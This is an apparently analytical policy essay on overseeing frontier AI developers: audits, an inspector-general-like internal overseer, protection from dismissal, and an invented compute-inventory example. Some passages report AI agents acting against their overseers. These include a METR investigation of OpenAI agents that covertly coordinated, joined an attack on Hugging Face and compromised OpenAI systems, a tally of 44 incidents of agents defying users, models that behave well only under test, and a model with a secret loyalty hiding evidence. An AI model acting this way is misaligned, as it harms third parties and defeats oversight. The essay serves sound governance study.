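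Audits of the model cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Audits of governance are cheaper and last longer, but they can look reassuring while the systems are failing. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, had risk registers and written procedures but left known flaws unrepaired, and hackers exploited them. Audits of systems and governance matter most to anyone worried about an executive using a model in secret. The paper found little evidence that anyone was carrying out such audits at frontier AI developers.

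Professional standards call for auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues hesitate to apply this rule in full because someone who stole a model's weights through an auditor could do enormous harm. They sort information by how much its absence would hinder an audit and how dangerous a leak would be.

| Information | Examples | What auditors cannot do without it | Risk from a leak |
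|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Plan their audits or judge the board's oversight | Low |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, testing methods | Judge whether the controls are well designed | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Find out whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
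| Technical | Weights, system logs, test results, code | Check the model, or do more than a weak check of the systems | Highest |

For the most dangerous material, the paper suggests monitored rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different auditors. OpenAI did something similar when it gave Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, limited and temporary access to the private reasoning of two of its models. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should say that they can give only limited assurance and explain why.

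This resembles the IC IG's duty to certify full access and has the same weakness. Auditors plan their work from charts and lists of the company's units, so they would not plan to audit a project that appears on none of them.

The auditors could be employees, an outside firm or a mixture. The paper favours a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. The company could then show its most sensitive material to the head of audit alone, and the specialists would have to rely on answers that internal staff had checked. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, worked in roughly this way when it reviewed an Anthropic report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work. It relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. That is better than no review, but CIA staff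 seem to have made false claims to the agency's inspector general even though he could read their files.

Company auditors who come from the safety teams may end up judging controls they helped to design. The paper suggests a waiting period before they audit those controls. CIA inspectors faced a similar conflict of interest before Congress created the statutory inspector general's office.

Companies normally audit their riskiest activities once a year. That may be too slow for frontier AI developers, since the computing power used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months. Gomez and colleagues would keep the yearly audit for governance, audit areas where something has gone wrong more often, and allow reviews of six to eight weeks when a new problem appears. They also suggest software that checks the company's systems continuously. It might detect an executive's unusual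 use of an unreleased model even if nobody complains. The people who run the software would also need oversight.

### Protecting the people who check

Caputo, writing for the legal website Lawfare in October 2024, examined who checked the safety of OpenAI's models. An OpenAI team tested new models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, the membership changed every year, and nothing in OpenAI's published rules protected members from removal. The board therefore relied on people the chief executive controlled for information it might need to overrule him.

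Caputo proposes that OpenAI protect both groups against removal, let the board ratify appointments, and set aside money for them that does not depend on the company's growth. He borrows these ideas from agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which funds itself from interest on government securities and whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. Safety researchers could then object to a release with less fear of losing their jobs. He admits this would slow the company down but thinks it worthwhile because a company's interest in profit can diverge from the public interest.

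Another of Caputo's models, the Federal Trade Commission, lost its removal protections in *Slaughter*. That does not undermine his proposal, because a company's board faces no constitutional obstacle to promising its safety staff secure jobs. A bigger problem is that the company makes the promise to itself, so a board under the chief executive's influence could rewrite the rules or fail to enforce them. Caputo accepts that some outside regulation would still be necessary.

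His proposal also protects the people who do the safety work rather than a separate group that checks it. Job security would make the testers more willing to report a dangerous model, but it would not help anyone find a project the testers had never heard of.

### An inspector general for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people in every kind of mental work. It takes no position on whether the government should do so. Such a project might have an inspector general from the start. If it were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could examine it, and the public would get an unclassified version of the regular reports to Congress within 60 days.

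She doubts that this office, or the audit agency that works for Congress, knows enough about AI to judge whether the project's safety measures work. One of her solutions is a special inspector general, like those the government created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank rescue after the 2008 financial crisis. The staff could come from independent research groups or from other dangerous industries. They would try to show how the safety measures could fail, as a team at Anthropic already does with that company's methods. This takes expertise, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

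A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of a model's development, and a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, would have to approve the next stage. The special inspector general would not decide whether work should stop, and so would stay out of the project's decisions, as Congress intended for other inspectors general.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a process for settling technical disagreements, modelled on the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of nuclear power. Three people outside the employee's chain of command would hear the case, and a stand-in could argue it to keep the employee anonymous. An employee in a small compartment might find this safer than sending the director a written complaint. She would also change the law that protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the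 public, since dangers from AI may be hard to prove in advance. Contractors would need only a reasonable belief that speaking up would reduce the chance of catastrophe.

Her proposal for a special inspector general does not say who would appoint the official or what would prevent a dismissal. She considers the danger that the project would concentrate power serious but outside the scope of her paper. This is a large gap, because a government project would answer to the President. If the Defense Department's inspector general kept jurisdiction, the Secretary of Defense would still have the power to stop an inquiry. An expert inspector general would be better at finding an unsafe model than Storch would have been, but could be dismissed just as easily.

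### What the companies have promised

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises to do four things:

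- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
- give an internal team the power to make sure these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and see that the company fixes any problems.

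This is close to what Schuett proposed. One difference is that the internal team must ensure both that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated". If the team fixes the issues itself, it will be auditing its own work.

The accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or require a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its four promises do not require reporting to anyone outside the company, give auditors the right to see every project, or protect an auditor who reports bad news. The promises are mostly about how models behave, so an overseer who followed them exactly would look for a model that hacks into a website, but not for an executive who keeps a private version of the model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police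 yourselves". The signers did accept that turning the promises into law might make sense as the technology develops.

Trump later gave Jay Clayton, the DNI, charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to an October report by Gizmodo. The IC IG works under Clayton, but the four promises do not mention an inspector general. If Clayton does this work as DNI, the IC IG could argue for a right to examine how he does it. The argument would be weaker if the work were a separate assignment from the President. In either case the IC IG would be inspecting Clayton, not the companies, a distinction the Justice Department insisted on in the Ukraine case. Clayton could also use his veto to stop the inspection.

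Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by promising to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who are there every day are more likely than visiting auditors to hear about an unfamiliar project. But the promises came from the two people an overseer would most need to watch, and a chief executive can usually withdraw a voluntary promise.

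### An outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to study their behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail, so it is a good example of what invited outsiders can see.

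Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their private reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

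For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI used a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 more, including some duplicates. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. An inspector general would want to make the same check, but could demand missing files instead of relying on the company to invite them back.

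The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data, much as the IC IG's staff must ask other agencies. There was so much to read that they left most of it to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also used in the test and whose agents had joined the message board. METR acknowledges that the agents doing the reading made mistakes, and that it took a while to notice some of them.

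The seven questions that OpenAI and METR had agreed on limited the inquiry more than the missing data did. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or whether its own investigation was sound. OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, which ended on July 13, although the agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The IC IG would have chosen the questions and the dates, unless the director used the veto.

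OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except for a description of the general terms. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. It stands by its findings but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its wording. An inspector general does not need an agency's invitation to return, but may be tempted to go easy on the agency for other reasons.

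METR published its findings faster than most inspectors general, which was an improvement on their record. Its report appeared on August 26, about six weeks after the attack, while the public waited far longer to read Helgerson's review. OpenAI had reasons to cooperate, since Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI and the attack was public knowledge. The investigation also concerned agents that had disobeyed the company. An executive who had secretly ordered an attack would be unlikely to invite METR to investigate.

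METR wants outsiders to have more access than it received. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks they should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive private information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

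### Objections to outside and inside auditors

Many of these arrangements let the company choose its own auditor, which LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises in several laws and bills that rely on private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five such organisations in a trial, and their certificates would help a company defend itself in court. Developers would typically choose and pay the auditors, who would have a reason not to upset their clients. The directors of the DIA and the NGA choose their own inspectors general, which creates much the same problem.

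The FRONTIER Act would partly address auditors' dependence on the companies they audit by requiring them to be licensed and to report to the government as well as to the company. The accord requires neither. LawAI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. That could work well for accidents but seems poorly suited to abuses of power. Insurers pay when someone who was harmed makes a claim, and an executive quietly gathering power might not give anyone grounds for a claim until it was too late. The government could instead assign the auditors and bill the company. That would end the auditor's dependence on the company, but the dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025 suggest that officials might also prefer auditors who cause them no trouble.

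Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or give hackers another way in. The danger is real, particularly for the weights, and is the main reason Gomez and colleagues recommend an auditor inside the company. But many questions about an executive's conduct concern who used a model, who approved its use and what the logs recorded, and an auditor can often answer them without a copy of the weights. The METR report also shows that a company can protect its secrets without suppressing the findings. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked where it had done so.

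A final objection is that AI companies already employ safety teams, and another group would ask the same people the same questions. Schuett warns that a board can tire of uncoordinated reports, and recommends that the groups share information and combine their reports where they can. The objection is strongest when an auditor repeats tests that safety staff and outside evaluators have already run on a model. It is much weaker for questions about who can override a safety decision or use an unreleased model without a record, because a safety team that works under the chief executive is badly placed to investigate those questions.

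## Writing the office into an AI company: which rules carry over and which do not

An AI company would need an officer with an inspector general's right to see every project to find out who can use an unreleased model without leaving a record. Most of the rules for the Intelligence Community Inspector General (IC IG) would carry over to this officer with small changes. The main exception is the duty to report to Congress, because a company has no equivalent body. Protection against dismissal could be much stronger than the IC IG's, because the President's constitutional power to remove officials does not apply to a private employer.

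### What each rule becomes

| Rule for the IC IG | Failure it met | Version for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Access despite compartments | The NSA's inspector general could not ask about a program he had never heard of | Access to every project, and an inventory that the overseer can check against computing records |
| Duty to cooperate | Officials who had left government declined interviews | A duty that lasts after people leave, with independent directors deciding on penalties for senior staff |
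| Director's veto, with reasons to Congress in seven days | Stalling stops an inquiry without any notice to Congress | A short delay that only independent directors can order, with reasons to an outside body |
| Complaint channel | The Gabbard complaint waited eight months for delivery instructions | Direct contact with the outside body if nobody provides a secure route in seven days |
| Own counsel and budget | The White House withheld a legal opinion from the NSA's inspector general | Own lawyer, access to the company's legal advice, and a budget fixed for several years |
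| Notice before removal | Forced leave in 2020, no notice at all in 2025 | Dismissal only for cause, with a court able to reverse it |
| Qualified successor | The rule does not clearly cover dismissals | The deputy takes over after any departure |

The access rule needs the most additions, because it helps only if the overseer knows that a project exists. The company would therefore have to keep an inventory of every training run and model, including private versions, that lists who can use each one and how much computing power it consumes. *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's guidelines for large banks, recommends that internal auditors have "full and unconditional access" to records and that senior managers tell them about new projects early.

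Facebook, now Meta, already has to produce something like an inventory. The FTC (2019) announced that the company would pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a 20-year order to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order, which dates from 2020, requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product and send an outside assessor a list of the resulting decisions each quarter. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must also certify each quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and a false certification exposes him to civil and criminal penalties.

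An AI company's chief executive could certify the project inventory in the same way. The Facebook order lets Zuckerberg rely on assurances from his staff. That is fair to an executive who honestly did not know about a project, but it would not excuse one who left his own project off the list.

Cooperation may be easier to secure in a company than in an intelligence agency. A company can write a duty to answer the overseer into employment contracts and severance agreements, so that it still applies after people leave. It could also accept the Facebook order's ban on misrepresenting any material fact to the assessor. Independent directors would have to decide on penalties for senior staff, since a chief executive is unlikely to punish people who kept his secrets from the overseer.

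The director's veto would be useful in a company too. If the security team is quietly watching an employee it suspects of selling secrets, a visit from the overseer's staff could warn him. But independent directors should be the ones to order a delay in the overseer's work, and the delay should expire after about a month unless they renew it. The rule would also have to treat an unanswered request from the overseer as a refusal after a fixed number of days, or managers would stall instead of asking for a delay.

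Frontier AI developers work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the government, rather than the company, decides who may see a classified project. A chief executive could therefore put a project beyond the overseer's reach by moving it into a classified contract. Congress could require agencies to clear the overseer for access before they sign such contracts, or it could leave those projects to the contracting agency's inspector general, who would need a list of them.

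Company employees can complain more easily than intelligence employees, because telling an official a company's secrets is not usually a crime. American trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected breach of the law to the government. It does not clearly protect someone who reports a dangerous project that breaks no law, so the complaint channel should cover serious risks as well as crimes.

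The overseer would need a lawyer who works for nobody else in the company, as the IC IG has, and a right to read the company's legal advice. The Facebook order does not grant this right, because it lets the company withhold material for which it can reasonably claim legal privilege. That could include a document like the legal opinion on Stellar Wind.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects the audit committee of a bank's board to approve the internal auditors' budget, and the auditors' pay not to depend on the departments they audit. AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares. An overseer with a large holding could lose a lot of money by reporting a scandal, so it would be better to pay the overseer in cash.

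The successor rule needs only to cover dismissals explicitly and to exclude anyone who has recently worked for the chief executive. The U.S. Code also bars an acting IC IG from holding a second inspector general's post. A company should copy this rule too, because giving the job to someone already too busy is an easy way to weaken the office.

### The missing Congress

The DNI does not choose the members of Congress, who can summon witnesses and control the agencies' funding. An AI company's overseer could report to the board, an outside trust, a regulator or a legislature, but none of these has all of Congress's advantages over an agency.

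On paper, the board is the strongest candidate for the role Congress plays. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, according to Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*. A board can dismiss a chief executive quickly, whereas Congress can remove a Director of National Intelligence only by impeachment.

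But shareholders elect the board, and the chief executive may control most of their votes. vLex's *Is Your Board Compliant* describes Zuckerberg as having "almost unchecked power and influence" over Facebook because of its two classes of shares, and as able to add or remove directors without cause. A chief executive can also prevail over the board without controlling shareholder votes, as Altman did when he returned to OpenAI within days of the board dismissing him.

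The FTC tried to fix this at Facebook. Its order created a privacy committee of independent directors, and a separate independent committee controls appointments to it. Shareholders with at least two-thirds of the votes must approve the removal of a member for good-faith committee work, or for any other reason if the aim is to get around that rule. According to the FTC's fact sheet, the committee must also meet the assessor every quarter "without management present".

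A similar arrangement would suit a lab overseer, but it has two weaknesses. A founder with two-thirds of the votes could single-handedly remove a committee member. Committee members also remain directors, and the order leaves their ordinary duties to the company unchanged, so a conscientious director might see nothing wrong with a secret project that makes the company dominant.

An outside trust would give some influence to people who do not depend on the shareholders. Anthropic has one, whose trustees hold no shares and choose some of the company's directors. An unfavorable report from an overseer would give such trustees a reason to choose different directors. But they learn about the company mostly from the company, and they cannot summon witnesses. Their powers also may not last, since Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the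 trustees' consent.

A regulator can demand documents and seek penalties even if the board disagrees. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects bank supervisors to meet a bank's internal auditors periodically and to decide each time whether senior managers should attend. Facebook's assessor sends its reports to the FTC as well as to the company, and may not withhold documents from the FTC by claiming they are trade secrets.

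The first of those reports shows how slowly this can work. In July 2021 the assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported "gaps and weaknesses" in how Facebook had organised its privacy program, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The public learned of the report in May 2023, when the FTC cited it in a proposal to tighten the order and called the deficiencies a substantial risk to the public. The agency redacted further details. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it had made an intensive effort to address the findings. It also sued to stop the FTC from reopening the order. The lawsuit was still going in April 2026, almost five years after Protiviti's report, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026).

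American regulators also increasingly answer to the President. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the three commissioners due to decide the case against Meta in 2023, was later dismissed, which led to the Supreme Court's ruling on removal. A chief executive on good terms with the President may have little to fear from the FTC, and if the President were involved in the executive's plan, reporting it to a regulator could make things worse.

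Congress could receive the reports itself. It can subpoena a company, and the President's opponents in Congress would have a reason to read reports that a friendly regulator ignored. But Congress does not control AI companies' budgets, so its influence depends on the contracts it pays for and the laws it might pass. Fines are a poor substitute for control of the budget. The FTC's $5 billion penalty against Facebook was a record for the agency, but vLex estimates that it equalled only about 59 days of the company's operating expenses. A chief executive would fear a regulator with the power to stop the company from training or selling models much more than a fine.

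The overseer should probably send the same report on the same day to a committee of independent directors and to a regulator. The directors can act fastest, and the regulator matters if the chief executive controls the directors. If the company still refuses access after a fixed period, the report should go automatically to committees of Congress, in case the President controls the regulator. The committees would need to know what the overseer asked for and who refused, but not how the company trains its models.

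### Protecting the overseer from dismissal

Congress could protect a lab overseer from dismissal, which it cannot safely do for an inspector general, because *Slaughter* does not cover a company's employees. Federal law already lets courts reinstate some whistleblowers fired by listed companies. But if Congress also gave the overseer government powers, such as the power to issue subpoenas, a court might treat the overseer as a federal official, which would revive the constitutional problem.

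The EU's data protection law gives strong protection to an officer inside a company. Organisations that monitor people on a large scale must appoint a data protection officer, who checks that they obey the rules on personal data. Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, requires the organisation to give this officer resources and access. It also forbids the organisation to tell the officer how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

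This ban depends on the employer's motive, so a company can claim that it dismissed the officer for some other reason. German law closes much of this gap by requiring just cause to dismiss any officer whom the company is legally obliged to appoint. In July 2018 the company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer because it planned to outsource the work. The lower German courts held that a reorganisation was not just cause, so the dismissal was invalid. In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's top court ruled that EU countries may protect these officers more strongly than EU law does, as long as companies can still dismiss one who is unqualified or does not do the job properly.

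As a reason for dismissal, "reorganisation" is about as uninformative as the "changing priorities" that Trump's personnel office cited in 2025, but the German courts could act on it because a dismissal without just cause has no legal effect under German law. The 2022 Act on inspectors general lacks that remedy. For an AI company, the biggest flaw in the European model is that the data protection officer reports to the highest level of management, which may include a lab overseer's main suspect.

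Strong protection also makes it harder to remove the wrong person. According to JD Supra, the German chipmaker X-FAB dismissed its data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the state data protection authority. The officer was also a leading member of the works council, which represents employees, and the company argued that the two roles could conflict. Two German courts nevertheless upheld his claim to keep the post before the case went to the EU court. A law for AI companies should specify which other jobs an overseer may not hold, to avoid such disputes.

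Banking rules give the chief auditor less security but do more to alert outsiders. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision expects a bank to tell its supervisor promptly when the head of internal audit leaves and why, and suggests that the supervisor consider meeting the person who left. Under the Central Bank of Bahrain's *Permanency of the Internal Audit Function* (2018), the central bank will always hold that meeting. This rule would be easy to copy, though it does not limit the reasons a bank may dismiss its auditor. It would be safer in a law than in an agency's guidelines, which are easier to change. In December 2025, the OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, proposed amending its standards for large banks, which include a part on internal audit (OCC, 2025).

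Without a law, the company would have to restrict itself, and corporate law makes this difficult. A later board could argue that a promise to keep the overseer unlawfully limits its power to run the company. A Delaware court considered a similar question about the investment bank Moelis & Company, which had given its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, approval rights over most company decisions. In February 2024, the court held those terms void because they restricted the board too much. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2026 because the pension fund that challenged the terms had sued too late, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*.

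The Delaware Supreme Court left open how far a contract may bind a board, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure Not Policy*. A 2024 amendment to Delaware law allows many terms that bind the board in agreements with shareholders, as long as the company's charter could lawfully contain them, according to Governance Intelligence. The amendment helps a founder more than an overseer, who may own no shares. A company could perhaps make the promise to an outside trust that owns shares, and let the trust enforce it.

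The charter is a safer place for the promise, because Delaware law allows a charter to limit the board's power. But shareholders can amend a charter with the board's agreement, and a founder may control both. The FTC dealt with this by making Facebook put the two-thirds rule in its charter and forbidding the company to change the rule while the order lasts. It also gave a majority of the privacy committee sole power to remove the company's privacy compliance officers. A founder could agree to similar terms but, without an order or a law to prevent it, could probably undo them later.

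### An invented example: seven missing units

In this invented example, a developer must keep an inventory of its projects, and its founder, who is also the chief executive, controls the board. The overseer may report problems to a regulator. In one month, the company's data centres supply 100 units of computing power. The inventory accounts for 93 of them (60 for training the next model, 20 for serving customers and 13 for smaller experiments), leaving seven that match no listed project.

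The gap may have an innocent cause, such as a crashed training run or a test that an engineer forgot to record. The overseer asks the managers who schedule the machines, but they say they are not allowed to discuss the work. On day 10 the overseer asks to see the project, and the chief executive's office refuses. On day 12, before the overseer has told anyone outside, the chief executive dismisses the overseer and blames a reorganisation.

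The table shows what the regulator then learns under three different rules on dismissal.

| Day | Written reasons only | 30 days' notice, no forced leave | Dismissal only for cause, with the overseer in post until a court decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | That the company is reorganising. The overseer loses access at once | That the company is reorganising. The overseer keeps working | That the company is reorganising. The overseer keeps working and goes to court |
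| 13 | Nothing new | That seven units are missing and the company refused entry, with the records | The same, with the records |
| 42 | At best, the former overseer's account from memory | The overseer leaves, and the deputy takes over the inquiry | The overseer is still asking to see the project |
| Months later | Whatever the regulator has found on its own | Whatever the regulator and the deputy have found | Also whether the court accepts the reorganisation as a cause |

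If the company only has to give reasons for the overseer's departure, the regulator gets a letter that doesn't mention the missing units. The regulator may hear about them if it has to interview departing overseers, as Bahrain's central bank does with chief auditors, and if the overseer's duty of secrecy has an exception for that interview. By then someone at the company may have relabelled the seven units as part of the training run.

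Thirty days' notice helps a great deal because it gives the overseer time to send the records while they still exist. But it does not give the overseer access to the project, so the chief executive could refuse entry for 30 days and hope that the deputy does not press for it. The law should also make a dismissal without notice void. Otherwise the company could skip the notice and argue, as the government did successfully in *Storch*, that losing a month's work is too small a harm for a court to reinstate the overseer.

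The third rule stops the company from using delay to get rid of the overseer, but only if the overseer stays in post while the court considers the case. That could take years, since Leistritz's officer was still in litigation almost four years after her dismissal. If the dismissal took effect on day 12 and the court reversed it years later, the regulator would learn no more in the first month than under the weakest rule. An incompetent overseer would also stay until the court ruled, so an AI company would need a fast procedure and a judge who could hear secret evidence.

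The overseer should have reported the gap on the day of the refusal. The regulator would then have known about it before the dismissal under all three rules, and the chief executive would have had less reason to dismiss anyone. A rule could require the overseer to report any gap above a set size that the company has not explained within a few days. Some of those reports would be about crashed training runs, and a regulator might tire of them, but a few false alarms a year seem acceptable.

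A careful executive could still hide the project from this comparison. He could charge the seven units to the 60-unit training run from the start, so that the totals matched, or rent computing power elsewhere through another company. The overseer would also need to inspect some listed projects at random and see the company's payments to outside suppliers.

### The risks of an officer who sees everything

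An overseer with these powers might know more about the company than anyone except its chief executive. Foreign intelligence services would want to recruit the overseer, and competitors would want to hire them. At the NSA, giving the inspector general access would have added one person to a list of hundreds. An AI company might share its best training methods with only a few dozen people, so an overseer with a staff of ten would add much more risk.

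The overseer could do much of the work from logs, without a copy of the weights, and the company could let the overseer's staff test models only on company machines. This would make the weights harder to steal, but the staff would then depend on the company to give them the right model.

Another safeguard is to give each staff member access to only a few projects, while the overseer reads the whole inventory. A spy who recruited a staff member would then learn less. But no staff member could notice a pattern across projects, just as the translator and the budget officer could not in the embassy example. Giving two or three people full access would be a reasonable compromise.

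The company should also record every file that the overseer's staff open. If the company's own security team reads that record, though, executives will know what the overseer is looking for. Someone outside the company should review the record instead, which means trusting one more person.

Existing rules for data protection officers and auditors offer some protection against an overseer misusing what it learns. Data protection officers have a duty of secrecy, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tells auditors not to use confidential information for personal gain. It also recommends rotating audit staff and barring them from auditing their former departments until a "cooling-off" period has passed. A lab overseer could serve one fixed term and accept a ban on working for any AI developer for some years afterwards. The ban would leave the office with less expertise, because many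 of the few qualified people would not take a job that kept them out of the rest of the industry.

The overseer's own tools could also be a weak point. If the staff used the company's own model to read its records, as METR did at OpenAI, and an executive had given that model a secret loyalty, it might leave out the evidence against that executive. A competitor's model would avoid this problem but would have to read the company's secrets. The overseer could instead use an openly available model on separate machines and have people check samples of its work, though that model may be less capable.

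Even if nobody steals the knowledge concentrated in an overseer's office, the overseer could misuse it by threatening executives with exposure or favouring one faction on the board. The danger grows if the overseer can also stop the company's work. In 2023, the FTC proposed banning Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches".

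The objection is somewhat persuasive, especially for a company whose products may affect national security. Congress had a similar reason for giving inspectors general the power to report but not to command. An overseer who could only report could not halt a dangerous training run, so the independent directors or the regulator would need to be able to halt one within hours.

A single overseer for the whole industry would be cheaper and could compare companies, but that person would know every leading developer's secrets, and a President who gained influence over the post could learn them all. Separate overseers who send the regulator their findings, without the technical details, would be safer. They could also review one another's offices, as inspectors general do, so that a chief executive who complained about an overseer would not investigate the complaint.
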